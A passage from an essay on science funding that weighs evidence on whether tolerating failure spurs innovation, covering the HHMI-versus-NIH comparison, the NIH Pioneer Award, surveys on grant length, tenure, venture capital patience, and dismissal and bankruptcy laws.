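HHMI's judges could read the candidates' papers, ask colleagues and form an impression of the person, so they knew things that the economists could not measure. Azoulay and colleagues interviewed senior HHMI administrators about what the judges looked for and built those criteria into their estimates. But their model explains only 16% of the variation in who got an appointment, and Ricón doubts that the rest was chance. He suggests that using text from the candidates' papers might have improved the model.

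The low figure of 16% is a problem only if the judges' private impressions helped them predict who would succeed later, which they probably did, at least a little. If HHMI had chosen at random among equally good scientists, no model could have predicted its choices, and the comparison would have been excellent.

Ricón explains how this could mislead the economists by comparing scientists to fund managers. Among 100 managers with excellent returns over the past five years, some are skilled and others were lucky, but their records look the same. Over the next five years, the skilled managers continue to do well while the lucky ones fall back to the average. If HHMI can spot skill, its investigators will resemble the skilled managers and the controls will include many who were lucky, even though the two groups' publication records match on the day of appointment. In the study's graphs, the controls'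 output of top papers does decline afterwards, and Ricón notes that the paper doesn't explain why.

The simplest version of this story doesn't fit the timing well. If luck explained the gap, the groups should have started to diverge straight away, but they stayed level for three years. A version that fits better is that the judges may have noticed when a candidate had just begun something promising, which would take several years to show up in highly cited papers. Exploration under patient funding would produce the same delayed gap, so we can't tell from the delay which of them happened.

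Ricón also compares the best scientists in each group. Over their careers, the most successful of the 73 investigators had 144 papers in the top 1%, and the most successful of the 393 controls had 38. With so many more controls, the top control should have done about as well as the top investigator if the groups were alike. HHMI's support could have caused part of the career difference, but not the difference before appointment, when the leading investigator already had 2.7 times as many such papers as the leading control.

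Azoulay and colleagues reply that HHMI investigators also had more flops, which would not be expected if HHMI had merely picked brilliant people. As explained above, the flops are weaker evidence for this than they seem. They also point out that before appointment the two groups were well matched in the novelty of their topics and the breadth of journals citing them, so HHMI had not obviously picked people who were already exploring. Finally, they note that similar scientists, and sometimes the same ones, judge both HHMI competitions and early-career prizes, so HHMI's judges were unlikely to be better than prize judges at spotting people who were "itching to branch out".

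The point about the judges isn't very persuasive, because prize committees choose people at an earlier stage, and the same judge with several more years of evidence should choose better. Matching on novelty helps more, but it can't account for plans that a scientist has not yet acted on. The economists acknowledge that they cannot rule out that elite judges are skilled at finding people destined to push science forward.

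They also considered whether scientists already inclined to explore had sought out HHMI, and answered that universities chose the nominees. Ricón replies that universities knew what HHMI liked and would have nominated such people anyway. The researchers' answer doesn't apply to recent cohorts, because scientists now apply directly, according to eCALS's *Howard Hughes Medical Institute Investigator Program competition now open* (2019).

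Ricón's most damaging point is that the headline 97% comes from the weighted differences-in-differences estimate, which the economists admit is more vulnerable to trends that began before appointment. Their unweighted estimate for top-1% papers is 43%.

If the number of top papers nearly doubled while total output rose by 39%, the investigators were doing a different kind of science, or doing it much better. If top papers rose by 43% and total output by close to 39%, they may just have been doing more of the same. The plain method might also give a lower figure for total output, which would restore some of the contrast. An effect of 43% would still be large for a change in funding rules, but most of it could then come from running a bigger laboratory.

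### Larger budgets

An HHMI investigator's funding was worth roughly two to three R01 grants. Ricón puts it at about $1 million a year, while the average R01 works out to $340,000 to $570,000 a year on Azoulay's figures. These amounts are from well after the 1990s, but their ratio gives some idea of the difference in funding then.

We don't know how much richer the HHMI laboratories were overall. Many controls held more than one NIH grant, and many HHMI investigators kept their NIH grants. The investigators started with 1.35 times as much NIH funding as the controls and ended with 0.82 times as much, so HHMI's money partly replaced NIH's. Azoulay points out that the controls often ran large, well-financed laboratories too, but the budget data have gaps, so the HHMI investigators may still have done better partly because they had more money.

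Whether HHMI investigators published more per dollar than the controls depends on how much the appointment raised their laboratories' total budgets. If budgets rose by more than 39%, the investigators published fewer papers per dollar. Their advantage in top-1% papers per dollar disappears at a 97% increase if the higher estimate is taken at face value, and at a 43% increase under the lower one. The study therefore provides no evidence that HHMI got more papers for its money, and HHMI may well have got fewer.

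NIH's advantage in papers per dollar isn't necessarily a reason to prefer its approach, because that measure counts a routine paper the same as a major discovery. A funder that wants major discoveries may be right to pay more per paper. But a funder with a fixed budget has to compare one HHMI-style appointment with the two or three ordinary grants it could fund instead, and the study did not make that comparison.

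### Prestige

An HHMI appointment is a well-known honor, so readers may cite an investigator's papers more even if the science is no better. A later study co-authored by Azoulay measured this effect using papers that investigators had published shortly before their appointments. HHMI can't have improved those papers, so any extra citations must come from the honor. Grant reports in *The HHMI Bump* that the researchers compared more than 3,600 papers by 424 HHMI investigators with the same number by other scientists. The investigators' papers received 12% more citations than expected, and the increase was larger for papers in new areas of research or in less prominent journals.

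A 12% increase in citations could raise the number of highly cited papers by more than 12%. Among highly cited papers, the number with more than c citations often falls roughly as 1/c². If so, giving every paper 12% more citations would put about 25% more papers above any given high citation threshold. Prestige that raised citations only for papers published after appointment could then account for more than half of a 43% effect.

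The prestige of an HHMI appointment probably inflates the results somewhat, mainly by drawing readers to work in new areas, but probably doesn't explain most of them. Papers published before the appointment also gained citations from it, which raises the starting point in a before-and-after comparison and cancels some of the bias. Prestige should also act quickly, but the gap between the investigators and the NIH grantees took four or five years to open. It should also keep some papers from being flops, but the investigators' share of flops barely changed.

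The honor could also have affected the controls. *Status Spillovers* found that papers closely related to the work of future HHMI appointees lost a substantial number of citations once HHMI announced the appointments. It doesn't show whether this happened to the control group in the HHMI comparison, but if some controls worked on similar topics, part of their unexplained decline may have come from attention shifting to the HHMI investigators.

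### Better students and postdocs

In the unadjusted data, the HHMI investigators trained about five times as many future early-career prize winners as the controls did. Azoulay and colleagues think talented young researchers with a taste for exploration probably sought out HHMI laboratories. This wouldn't make their estimates wrong, because the laboratories would still have produced better work. But some of those young researchers would have done excellent work elsewhere, and to that extent HHMI moved breakthroughs from one laboratory to another without adding to the total.

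The pattern may also reinforce itself. Cory Miller, a neuroscientist at the University of California, San Diego, who is not an HHMI investigator, said that the vast majority of appointees had trained with one (Montanari, 2024, *Howard Hughes Medical Institute to limit eligible universities for Investigator Program*). If so, HHMI may be good at training scientists, or its judges may favor a familiar background. The comparison with NIH grantees can't distinguish between these explanations.

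Sorting matters most for a funder thinking of copying HHMI on a large scale, because the best postdocs can't work in every laboratory, even if every laboratory gets a five-year term with a lenient first review. When Azoulay wrote the teaching case, HHMI was appointing about 20 investigators a year, while NIH was giving R01s to around 2,000 new investigators. Azoulay told MIT News that the paper's conclusion was "not that the NIH should transform itself into a version of the HHMI".

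### HHMI in 2026, and the missing replication

HHMI gives investigators longer terms now than it did in the 1990s. The American Society for Cell Biology reported that the investigators chosen in 2018 were the first group to receive seven-year terms instead of five-year terms. The term is still seven years in 2026, and investigators can renew it indefinitely if their reviews are successful. They remain HHMI employees based at their own institutions. Candidates must have held an independent faculty position for at least seven years, and there is no upper limit on career stage.

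HHMI's awards have grown, and so has the competition for them. The 19 investigators in the 2018 group were chosen from 675 eligible applicants and received roughly $8 million each over seven years. GEN's *HHMI Names 26 New Investigators While Investing $300M in Their Work* reports that in 2024 HHMI chose 26 people from nearly 1,000 and gave them roughly $11 million each. The competition used to open every three years, but UC Davis Health's *HHMI Competitions* now lists it as opening every five, with applications opening on September 28, 2027.

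HHMI still offers the phase-down, now called a "phase-out". Under its *Investigator Phase-out and Gift Options*, an investigator who fails a review gets two more years on full salary with an unchanged laboratory budget. A new investigator can therefore count on about nine years of funding, compared with seven for the people in the study. Someone who has passed at least two reviews can ask to skip the next one and leave after a phase-out of up to five years. With seven-year terms, that person could be funded for 26 years (three full terms plus five years) with only two full reviews after appointment. HHMI has to approve the request, and the investigator can't withdraw it.

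Nobody appears to have replicated or re-analyzed the original comparison. When Ricón looked in 2020, the paper had more than 400 citations, but he found no attempt to challenge it. That is surprising for a result that people use to argue for changing how governments fund science. The comparison covers only 73 HHMI investigators, appointed over three years, and both HHMI and NIH have since changed their rules somewhat.

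HHMI could help by releasing data on finalists who narrowly missed an appointment. These finalists would make better controls than the prize winners, because the judges also reviewed them and thought them nearly as good. Researchers could also test the effect of the switch to seven-year terms by comparing the 2018 group with earlier ones, though they would have to account for any change in budgets. If the benefits again took four to five years to appear, they would have begun around 2023, and papers from then are only now collecting the citations needed to judge them.

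## What do other grants, tenure and surveys of researchers show?

We could check the HHMI result against another funder that picks outstanding scientists, lets them take risks, and has records on the finalists it turned down. The NIH Director's Pioneer Award comes close to fitting that description. NIH created it in 2004 for researchers who want to do something substantially different from their current work. Applicants write a five-page essay and need no preliminary data. Under recent terms, winners get $700,000 a year in direct costs for up to five years.

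### The Pioneer Award

An evaluation of the first three rounds covered 35 scientists who won the Pioneer award between 2004 and 2006. According to Ricón's post on Nintil, the evaluators compared them with finalists, HHMI investigators, R01 grantees with similar records, and randomly selected R01 grantees. They asked each scientist for their best papers, added others if someone named fewer than five, and had 94 experts rate a total of 1,923 papers for impact and innovation.

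Across all the measures, Ricón ranks the Pioneers and HHMI investigators about equal, followed by the finalists, the matched R01 grantees and the randomly chosen R01 grantees. The experts rated the HHMI work a little higher than the Pioneers'. The gap between the Pioneers and the matched grantees was large. A rating in the top quarter for matched grantees would have been near the bottom quarter for Pioneers.

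The Pioneers' citations look like what a funder of exploratory work would hope for. Their median citation count was about the same as the matched grantees', but their average was much higher because a few of their papers were cited extremely often. The Pioneers took longer to publish, and their papers then collected citations somewhat faster. Half of their papers appeared in the top 1% of journals, compared with 30% for the matched grantees.

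Picking better scientists could produce the same results. Comparing the Pioneers with the finalists should help to rule this out, but the finalists had slightly weaker citation records before the award. Judging from the graphs, Ricón thinks the gap was wider afterwards, which would suggest that the award helped. But there were only 35 winners and the average depends on a few papers, so one or two exceptional scientists could account for much of the difference.

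The finalists also differed in what they proposed. NIH wanted to fund work that nobody else would, so reviewers turned down some applicants they thought excellent because the proposals were too close to the applicants' existing research. One such applicant already had an R01 application pending in the same area. The winners may therefore have done more unusual work partly because NIH chose the more unusual proposals.

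An earlier evaluation found that about 80% of the applicants NIH turned down pursued at least part of their proposed work anyway, and 24% pursued all of it, using other grants or working without funding. For many of them, the award would have made the project bigger or faster, but the project did not depend on it. The same evaluators interviewed 21 Pioneers, of whom seven had changed their research plans and six thought their project had failed. That failure rate suggests that at least some of the projects were risky.

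### What the Pioneers cost

The evaluators also assembled 30 random sets of R01 grants, with each set costing as much as all the Pioneer awards combined. The Pioneers published fewer than 300 papers with their awards, and the same money spent on random R01s would have produced about twice as many. Most of the random sets also received more citations in total.

Total citations are a poor measure for an award meant to produce a few major discoveries, and Ricón found no figure for highly cited papers per dollar. Since the Pioneers published half as many papers per dollar, each of their papers had to be twice as likely to be a breakthrough for the award to break even. With papers in the top journals as a proxy for breakthroughs, the award breaks even if random R01 grantees placed 25% of their papers there, and comes out ahead if they placed fewer. The matched grantees placed 30% there, and random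 grantees, who mostly worked at less prestigious institutions, probably placed fewer. The award may therefore have been good value compared with ordinary grants. It looks like worse value compared with giving ordinary grants to equally accomplished people, who also received more citations per dollar.

The Pioneers had at most five years of funding with no chance of renewal, while HHMI investigators could reasonably expect more than ten years. The Pioneers still did nearly as well. If the two groups were equally able, the extra years made little difference over the period the evaluators studied. But the HHMI investigators were markedly younger, and the experts thought their research relied more on difficult or unproven techniques and had less clinical relevance. Such work may take longer to produce results.

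### Would researchers take more risks with longer grants?

Long grants usually come with more money, so the effects of time and money are hard to separate. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) found that, across 222,041 grants to large US research universities, an extra year came with about $500,000 more in total funding. Fewer than 1.5% of the grants lasted more than six years and paid less than $1 million. Because long, small grants were so rare, the economists asked researchers about hypothetical ones.

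In one survey, 4,175 professors at about 150 US institutions each imagined receiving a grant of a random size, between $100,000 and $2 million, and a random length, between two and ten years. They could spend it on any research but could not extend the deadline. They then picked, from a list of five, the two most important changes the grant would let them make.

The table converts the estimates into the effect of doubling a grant's length or its size, in percentage points.

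| Change | Share choosing it | Effect of doubling the length | Effect of doubling the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expand current projects | 61% | +1.2 | +1.8 |
| Pursue riskier projects | 53% | +0.8 | +1.2 |
| Work faster | 36% | −3.9 | −1.7 |
| Pursue less related projects | 33% | +0.6 | −1.1 |
| Improve accuracy or reliability | 17% | +1.2 | −0.2 |

Only the two effects on working faster and the effect of money on expanding current projects are statistically significant after allowing for the number of tests. So, on average, longer grants made people feel less hurried but did not make them noticeably bolder.

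Doubling the grant length raised the share choosing riskier projects by about 7 percentage points more among tenured professors than among untenured ones. Since the overall effect was close to zero, this implies a modest increase for tenured professors and none for the rest. Myers and Tham suggest that untenured researchers are evaluated on a timescale that makes an extra year or two of grant money irrelevant. This fits Manso's theory, because someone who will lose their job after four bad years still faces the threat of termination, even if their grant lasts for seven.

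The effects are small even for tenured researchers. Changes of the size funders actually make, around 15–30%, would shift the share choosing any of these strategies by only 1–2 percentage points.

More surprisingly, larger grants in the survey pushed researchers towards expanding their existing work. They may also have pushed researchers away from new directions, although that effect could be chance. One possible reason is that a new direction needs a suitable postdoc or other specialist, who is hard to find, so money beyond a certain amount is easier to spend on existing work. These results conflict with the common assumption that a bigger budget lets a laboratory explore, which is one explanation for why HHMI investigators changed topics more often.

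The survey is limited evidence. Only 3.3% of the people contacted completed it, although they resembled the others in their publications and funding. Respondents had nothing at stake, and people who have never had a ten-year grant may not know how they would behave with one. Each professor also decided what "riskier" meant. And since everyone had to choose exactly two changes, the survey could detect only shifts in priorities, not whether a grant would make someone both bolder and more careful.

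### Money against time

In a second experiment, Myers and Tham asked the same professors how much money a grant lasting six to ten years would have to provide to be as attractive as a grant of a given size lasting two to five years.

The economists assumed that a grant's value is proportional to A^γ × D^(1−γ), where A is the total amount, D is the number of years, and γ measures how much researchers care about money relative to time. They estimated γ at 0.77, so a 1% increase in money was worth as much as a little over a 3% increase in length. On average, a professor with a grant of about $780,000 would give up roughly $50,000 of it for an extra year.

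The extra year in this question only gave professors longer to spend the same money, with no promise of a more lenient review at the end. Professors who expected to win other grants had little reason to pay for that. This helps explain why the price seems low for something researchers often say they need. The result is evidence that researchers don't much value length by itself, but it doesn't show how much they would pay for failure tolerance.

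NIH offered researchers a similar trade with real grants in 2015, when NIGMS introduced the Maximizing Investigators' Research Award (MIRA), a version of NIH's R35 grant that supports a researcher's overall program. Compared with their usual funding, researchers got about 30% more time and 10–20% less money, along with more flexibility and less paperwork. With γ at 0.77, the average professor would give up only about 7% of the money for 30% more time, so most would find the terms poor unless the flexibility made up the difference. Some researchers were happy to accept less money for more stability, while others feared they would have to lay people off.

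The terms of a grant also affect who wants it. In the survey, the researchers most willing to accept less money for a longer grant tended to be younger and more cautious, do cheaper research, and have more trouble raising money elsewhere. Myers and Tham think this sorting probably matters more than any change in a given researcher's behavior. A funder offering long, modest grants to encourage risk-taking might therefore disproportionately attract people who dislike risk.

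### Longer commitments under a fixed budget

Even if researchers like longer grants, a funder that gives them can accept fewer new applicants each year. Suppose a funder has $100 million a year and each laboratory costs $500,000 a year. It can support 200 laboratories at a time, however long the grants last. With five-year grants, 40 places open up every year, but with ten-year grants, only 20 do. If 200 people apply each year, each applicant's chance falls from 20% to 10%. The funder also gives up some of its abandonment option, because money promised for the seventh year of a grant can't go to a better idea that appears in the meantime.

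Paying for grants in full at the start has a similar effect, but only temporarily. NIH has traditionally paid most grants one year at a time, and in 2025 it began paying for many more of them up front. If the funder in the example did this for all its new five-year grants, it would still owe $80 million in the first year to the 160 laboratories already partway through their grants. Under the old system, the remaining $20 million would have covered the first year of 40 new grants, but it would now pay for only 8 in full, at $2.5 million each. The number of new grants would rise to 16, 24 and 32 over the next three years and return to 40 in the fifth. Over the first four years, the funder would start 80 new grants instead of 160.

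Researchers who get an up-front grant are better protected against later budget cuts, so the funder's promise is more credible. But the grant doesn't last any longer than before, and the review at the end may be just as harsh. Unless the extra security leads to better research, the funder has turned away 80 applicants for little benefit.

Funders have missed chances to measure whether the benefits of long grants outweigh this drawback. The Canadian Institutes of Health Research put about a sixth of its budget into seven-year Foundation Grants, then decided to end the program because it distributed the money unevenly by gender, research area and institution. When Ricón looked in 2020, he found no analysis of whether the grants had led to better science. He also found little on how well the Investigator Awards had worked at Wellcome, a British foundation that had shifted money from funding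 specific projects to funding individual researchers.

### Does tenure make academics bolder?

Tenure is the strongest protection from failure that most academics get, since a tenured professor can have ten bad years and keep the job. If protection alone leads to breakthroughs, academics should make more of them after tenure.

Among economists, very highly cited papers become rarer after tenure. In *Do Economists Swing for the Fences after Tenure?*, Brogaard, Engelberg and Van Wesep (2018) followed everyone who passed through the top 50 economics and finance departments between 1996 and 2014. They reasoned that riskier work should produce more very highly cited papers ("home runs") and more barely cited ones. Instead, the number of papers and the share that were home runs both peaked around tenure and then fell for a decade. The pattern was similar in the top ten departments and among people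 who took more or less time to get tenure.

Annual publications fell by about 30% in the two years after tenure and by another 15% over the next eight, according to figures quoted in ArtsJournal's *Study*. Home runs fell by 30% and then by another 35%. Meanwhile, the number of poorly cited papers rose steadily, according to the draft abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Does tenure encourage risk-taking?* (2016).

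Some of the decline would probably have happened even if tenure hadn't changed how people work. Departments grant tenure to people who have just done unusually well, and some of them, like the lucky fund managers in Ricón's comparison, would have fallen back towards their usual level. Comparing people who got tenure at different career stages doesn't remove this problem, because the good run comes before tenure at every stage.

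Reduced effort seems a more natural explanation for most of the later decline than economists taking bolder gambles that failed. The two are hard to tell apart in one person, because someone who spends five years on a very hard problem and doesn't solve it will publish little, and so will someone who has stopped trying. But if hundreds of economists were taking good gambles over a decade, some should have succeeded, and the share of home runs should not have kept falling. A few very important results could still be too rare or too slow to show up in these figures.

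Giorgio Tripodi and colleagues (2025) measured novelty and success separately in a broader study of more than 12,000 US academics in 15 disciplines. Professors' work became more novel after tenure, which fits the case for protection. But Kellogg Insight's *Is Tenure a Golden Age for Research?* reports that professors generally published more papers in the top 5% of their subfield by citations before tenure than after it. Their most-cited paper also usually came before tenure, even after the researchers controlled for age.

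Novelty may explain part of the drop. Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The pivot penalty in research*, measured how far researchers moved from their earlier work across millions of papers and patents. The impact of their new work fell steeply the further they moved. Researchers who change fields lose some of the benefit of their expertise. Some may have moved because their old work had stopped going well, in which case the move did not cause all of the penalty.

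Tenure resembles the fixed wage in the lemonade-stand experiment, which left people free to explore but gave them little reason to explore carefully. Tenured professors still have reasons to do good work, including prestige and promotion, but their jobs no longer depend on it. The evidence on tenure is consistent with a similar mix of extra exploration and slacking.

Tenure doesn't give laboratory scientists much protection. Ricón points out that a US university typically pays a tenured scientist's salary for nine months a year, while the rest of the salary, the assistants and the materials have to come from grants. A tenured biologist who loses an R01 grant keeps the job but may lose the laboratory. The need for grants may explain why, as Tripodi and colleagues found, output usually stayed high after tenure in fields such as biology and chemistry but fell substantially in fields such as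 mathematics and sociology.

NIH's own laboratories go further, with about 1,200 principal investigators who don't have to compete for grants. By Ricón's rough count, they have won about 5 Nobel Prizes per thousand scientists, compared with 128 per thousand for HHMI investigators and about 0.5 for all NIH-funded researchers. These figures divide prizes from many decades by recent headcounts, so they are only useful for detecting very large differences. Still, HHMI's rate is about 25 times that of the NIH laboratories, even though both offer long, stable support. Most of this gap is probably because HHMI chose people who were already outstanding.

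### What this means for the HHMI finding

These results make it less likely that longer funding alone explains the success of HHMI investigators. On a rough reading of the survey by Myers and Tham, going from a three-year grant to seven years of funding would raise the share of tenured professors choosing riskier projects by only about 5 percentage points. So small a change in plans seems unlikely to increase top-1% papers by 43%, let alone nearly double them. The Pioneers also had generous funding and did excellent work, but their funder, like HHMI, chose scientists for their promise, so their success can't show that HHMI's results came from its rules.

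The tenure studies make HHMI's record look stronger. Academics who move into new areas usually get fewer citations, and Tripodi and colleagues also found fewer hits after tenure. HHMI investigators changed topics more than their peers and still had more hits. Either HHMI found people who could change direction without the usual loss, or its patience, money and demanding later review helped them do it. The second explanation fits Manso's combination of early tolerance and later reward.

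None of these studies tested leniency separately. To do that, a funder would have to give similar researchers the same money for the same number of years, and tell only a random half of them that reviewers would forgive failure at the first review.

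## What does corporate finance evidence show?

Venture capital firms fund start-ups in rounds, so at each round they can stop funding one that is struggling. In *Tolerance for Failure and Corporate Innovation*, Tian and Wang (2014) used records of how long these firms waited before doing so to compare companies that had gone public. Companies whose investors had waited longer in the past produced more patents, and those patents received more citations each. Patents cite the earlier patents they build on, so economists treat citations as a rough sign of an invention's importance.

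### How long investors waited

The database didn't show whether a start-up had missed its targets. In a 2010 draft, Tian and Wang therefore looked at start-ups that eventually failed, since most of these had probably been struggling for a while before the investor gave up. They measured an investor's failure tolerance as the average time between its first payment to a failed start-up and the end of its funding, weighted by the size of the investment. An investor that put $2 million into a start-up it dropped after one year, and $6 million into one it dropped after three, would score 2.5 years.

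The data covered financing from 1980 to 2006. A start-up counted as failed if its investors had written it off or if it had gone ten years without new financing. Tian and Wang gave each company that went public the score its investor had at the time of that investor's first investment in it, so the company's later success can't have affected the score.

They justified the measure with a simple stopping rule. Suppose an average start-up is worth $1 million to its investor after costs, and every progress report suggests that this one is $1.5 million worse than average. Reports are noisy, so the investor believes them only in part. After n reports, it estimates the start-up's value in millions as

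1 − 1.5 × nw/(1 + nw),

where w is how precise it thinks each report is, relative to what it knew at the start. It stops when the estimate reaches zero. If w is 1, that happens after two reports, and if w is 0.5, it happens after four. Halving the investor's trust in the reports always doubles the wait, so the wait can stand in for tolerance.

Both investors in this example have the same termination threshold, but the tolerant one thinks early bad news is less informative. Tian and Wang don't assume that either is right, because nobody knows how noisy the reports are.

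In Manso's theory, tolerance changes what the researcher chooses to try. The rule gives a different reason for tolerance. Even if the founders did exactly the same work under either investor, the tolerant one would keep some slow but inventive companies that the other would have closed. The patent results fit both explanations.

### Did tolerant investors choose better start-ups?

Good investors might be patient with companies and also choose more inventive ones. To separate the two, Tian and Wang compared companies that had the same lead investor at different times, when its record of past failures gave it different scores. This removes any permanent difference in investors' skill at choosing. They also controlled for each investor's experience and knowledge of the industry, which can change over time, and tried removing the part of the score related to skill at choosing. The link between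 tolerance and patents remained after each of these changes, and the first two made it stronger.

The controls for experience matter because the score tends to rise with an investor's age. A firm that opened five years ago can't have supported a failing company for eight years, however tolerant it is. Without those controls, comparing the same investor at two different times would partly measure what it had learned in between.

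Tian and Wang also found that the link between failure tolerance and patents was much stronger for start-ups that began in recessions, those at an early stage when the investor arrived, and those in industries where innovation is difficult, such as drugs. They argue that this supports their reading. If a high tolerance score only meant that an investor had found companies with great potential, the link should be stronger where potential easily turns into success, which is where failure is less likely.

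That argument is reasonable but not decisive, because skill at choosing might matter most among risky start-ups, where the gap between the best and the worst is probably larger. Still, the pattern fits the stopping rule well. Early results from a new drug company are a poor guide to its eventual worth, so an investor who reacts strongly to them will often be wrong.

Investors may also stop funding a project for reasons unrelated to it. Tian and Wang found that limited capital and career concerns made investors less tolerant of failure, and that less experienced firms were more exposed to both. A new firm presumably has less money for another round and a greater need for a quick success to help it raise its next fund. Some of the difference between new and established firms could come from the way the score rises with a firm's age. Still, a funder's patience clearly depends on its own circumstances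 as well as its opinion of the work.

### The cost of waiting

Tian and Wang looked for patents only among companies that had gone public, so their results show a benefit of tolerance without its full cost. Suppose two investors each back 20 start-ups at $1 million a year, and 2 from each group go public. The strict investor drops its 18 failures after one year, and the tolerant investor drops its 18 after three, spending $36 million more on failures. If the tolerant investor's two public companies have more patents, it will look better in a study of public companies, although the strict investor could have funded many more projects with the $36 million.

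The comparison also leaves out projects that investors never funded. Patient investors may be more selective, and in a model by Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, committing to tolerance makes investors less willing to fund the most radical projects. So the study is decent evidence that tolerant investors' successful companies are more inventive, but it doesn't show whether tolerance produces more inventions for the same money.

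### Long-term pay for heads of research

One failed project rarely threatens a large company with closure, but the company still has to decide how to pay the people in charge of research. From the late 1980s, American companies increasingly tied that pay to the company's economic goals. In *Innovation and Incentives*, Lerner and Wulf (2007) studied the heads of corporate research and development. Among companies with a central research organization, those that gave these heads more long-term incentives tended to have more heavily cited patents.

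These incentives included stock options, which give someone the right to buy shares later at a fixed price. An option pays well if the share price rises over several years. If the price ends up below the fixed one, the option is worthless, but the holder owes no money. A temporary fall does no lasting harm. Options thus resemble Manso's contract in combining early tolerance with later reward, although they don't protect anyone from dismissal.

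Lerner and Wulf found a correlation between options for research heads and better patents in companies with centralized research. This makes sense, because the head of research in such a company can redirect the work. But companies that expect important inventions may also be more willing to offer options, and ambitious research directors may ask for them, so the correlation doesn't show how much a given company's patents would improve if it changed its pay.

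*Motivating high-impact innovation*, a later study of chief executives, comes closer to a causal test. It used a change in American accounting rules that made companies count options as an expense, and the results suggested that long-term pay itself led to more patents and citations. The study also found more exploratory, high-impact inventions at companies whose chief executives had "golden parachutes", large payments on dismissal that work like the severance pay in the lemonade-stand experiment. But the accounting change concerned options, so it doesn't show that the parachutes caused those inventions.

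### Laws against unfair dismissal

Most American employees work "at will", which means their employer can dismiss them without giving a good reason. From the 1970s, state courts created exceptions. The most far-reaching was the good-faith exception, which let employees sue over dismissals made in bad faith. Thirteen states adopted it between 1970 and 1999. In California trials over wrongful dismissal from 1980 to 1986, employees won 68% of the time and received an average of $650,000, when their average salary was about $36,000.

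*Wrongful Discharge Laws and Innovation* (Acharya, Baghai and Subramanian, 2012) used data on 5,698 publicly listed companies from 1971 to 1999 to compare those in states that adopted these exceptions with those in states that didn't. After a state adopted the good-faith exception, its companies had 12.2% more patents a year and 18.8% more citations than they would otherwise have had, which implies about 6% more citations per patent. Research spending didn't rise noticeably, so the companies seem to have got more from the same budgets.

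The increase appeared from the second year after the change in the law, and only in industries that patent a lot. It remained when the economists left out California and Massachusetts, which together produced about a fifth of US patents. Courts were also unlikely to have had patents in mind, since the California precedent came from an airline employee's complaint of unfair dismissal.

The estimates are probably less precise than they look, because they depend on court decisions in only 13 states, two of which later reversed them. The estimates can also be biased if a law's effect keeps growing, because the method compares states that adopted late partly with states that adopted early. The economists' graph shows innovation continuing to rise for years after adoption.

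People often cite this study as evidence for tolerating failure, but its explanation is that the laws protected employees after they succeeded. Its example is the video-game developers Jason West and Vince Zampella, whom Activision fired in 2010. The two men claimed that the company fired them weeks before it was due to pay them royalties on a game that had made over $1 billion. Activision accused them of holding the game hostage to get more control.

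In their model, the threat of such a dispute reduces effort. Suppose a company could replace an inventor and still collect 60% of an invention's value. Only the other 40% depends on keeping the inventor, and if the company and inventor split that evenly, the inventor gets 20%. Now suppose a dismissed inventor has a 50% chance of winning damages worth 40% of the invention's value. The expected damages add another 20%, so the inventor can bargain for 40%. In the model, effort is proportional to this share, so effort doubles.

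The funder in Manso's contract faces the same temptation after a first success. The evidence from dismissal laws therefore supports the theory's case for rewarding later success at least as much as its case for tolerating early failure.

*Labor Laws and Innovation*, a 2010 working paper, argued that strict dismissal laws let companies commit to not punishing short-run failures. The version published in 2013 reported similar results but argued that the laws stopped employers from taking advantage of inventors after a success. Both explanations predict more patents, so patent counts can't show which is right.

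### Lenient bankruptcy laws

Bankruptcy law is more directly connected to failure. In a creditor-friendly system, lenders take control of a company that can't pay its debts and may close it to recover their money, while a debtor-friendly system gives managers a better chance of keeping the company going. Companies that borrow might therefore avoid risky research if they expect lenders to close them when the research fails.

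In *Bankruptcy Codes and Innovation*, Acharya and Subramanian (2009) tested this with US patents granted to foreign companies. From 1978 to 2002, twelve countries moved up or down a five-point scale of creditors' rights. Their 2008 manuscript reports that countries that weakened creditors' rights had 10.7% more patents, 15.4% more citations and 9.2% more companies filing patents than countries that made no change.

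They also report decreases of 9.7%, 13.3% and 8.4% for countries that strengthened creditors' rights. These decreases aren't separate evidence, because they estimated one effect and assumed that strengthening creditors' rights has exactly the opposite effect of weakening them.

The changes weren't a clean experiment either. Israel weakened creditors' rights partly to encourage entrepreneurs, while Finland and Indonesia did so during economic crises as part of larger reforms. Russia, Lithuania and Romania strengthened creditors' rights during their transition from communism, when much else was changing. The manuscript also counts Britain among the countries that strengthened creditors' rights, but describes its reform as weakening them.

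Some other checks are reassuring. The effect appeared only about two years after a change, was larger in industries that patent more, and persisted when the economists excluded countries that had changed their patent laws at around the same time. *Efficient Bankruptcy Bargaining Power and AI Innovation* (2025) reports that a shift in bargaining power from creditors to debtors led moderately distressed companies to hire more AI workers and produce more AI-related patents.

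### When leniency makes money harder to get

In *Debtor rights, credit supply, and innovation*, Cerqueiro, Hegde and colleagues found the opposite for small American companies. Founders often borrow against their own property, so personal bankruptcy law affects what they lose if the company fails. States differ in how much of a home's value a bankrupt person can keep, and have changed the amounts over time. Where the law protected debtors more, small companies produced fewer patents, and those patents were worse on average and varied less in quality.

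The fall in variation especially weakens the case for leniency, because it suggests that these companies experimented less. The economists attribute this to lenders becoming less willing to lend to people who could keep more of their property.

Cerqueiro and Penas (2017) found a similar problem among American start-ups. When states protected more of owners' property from creditors, start-ups whose owners had middling wealth got less credit and were less likely to survive. Those with poorer or richer owners were not harmed in this way. This fits the explanation about lenders, since the change mattered most for owners whose property had just become fully protected. Poorer owners probably had little for a lender to take before the change, and richer ones still had property beyond the limit.

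*Personal Bankruptcy Law and Innovation around the World* (Cumming, Morck and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025) examines personal bankruptcy reforms in 33 economies outside the United States between 1990 and 2002. Reforms that favoured debtors increased patents, citations and the number of companies patenting for the first time. The effects were mainly among companies without large existing patent collections, whose founders are most likely to have to pledge their own property.

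Perhaps the studies disagree because they looked at different kinds of leniency. American founders could already escape many of their debts through bankruptcy, and the states were changing how much property founders could keep afterwards. In a country where bankruptcy had offered little relief from debt, the first reform might encourage many people to start companies. Further protection might do less for founders while still making lenders more cautious. Babina, Koudijs and Li, in *Bankruptcy rules and innovation*, describe the same trade-off between founders' willingness to borrow and lenders' willingness to lend, and say it is an open question which effect is larger.

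Grant-makers don't expect repayment, so they won't withdraw for the reason a bank would. But leniency still uses someone's money. A foundation's donors may give less if they see their money going to failing projects, and these studies show that founders can end up doing less experimental work when the people funding them pull back.

### Patents and research without a product

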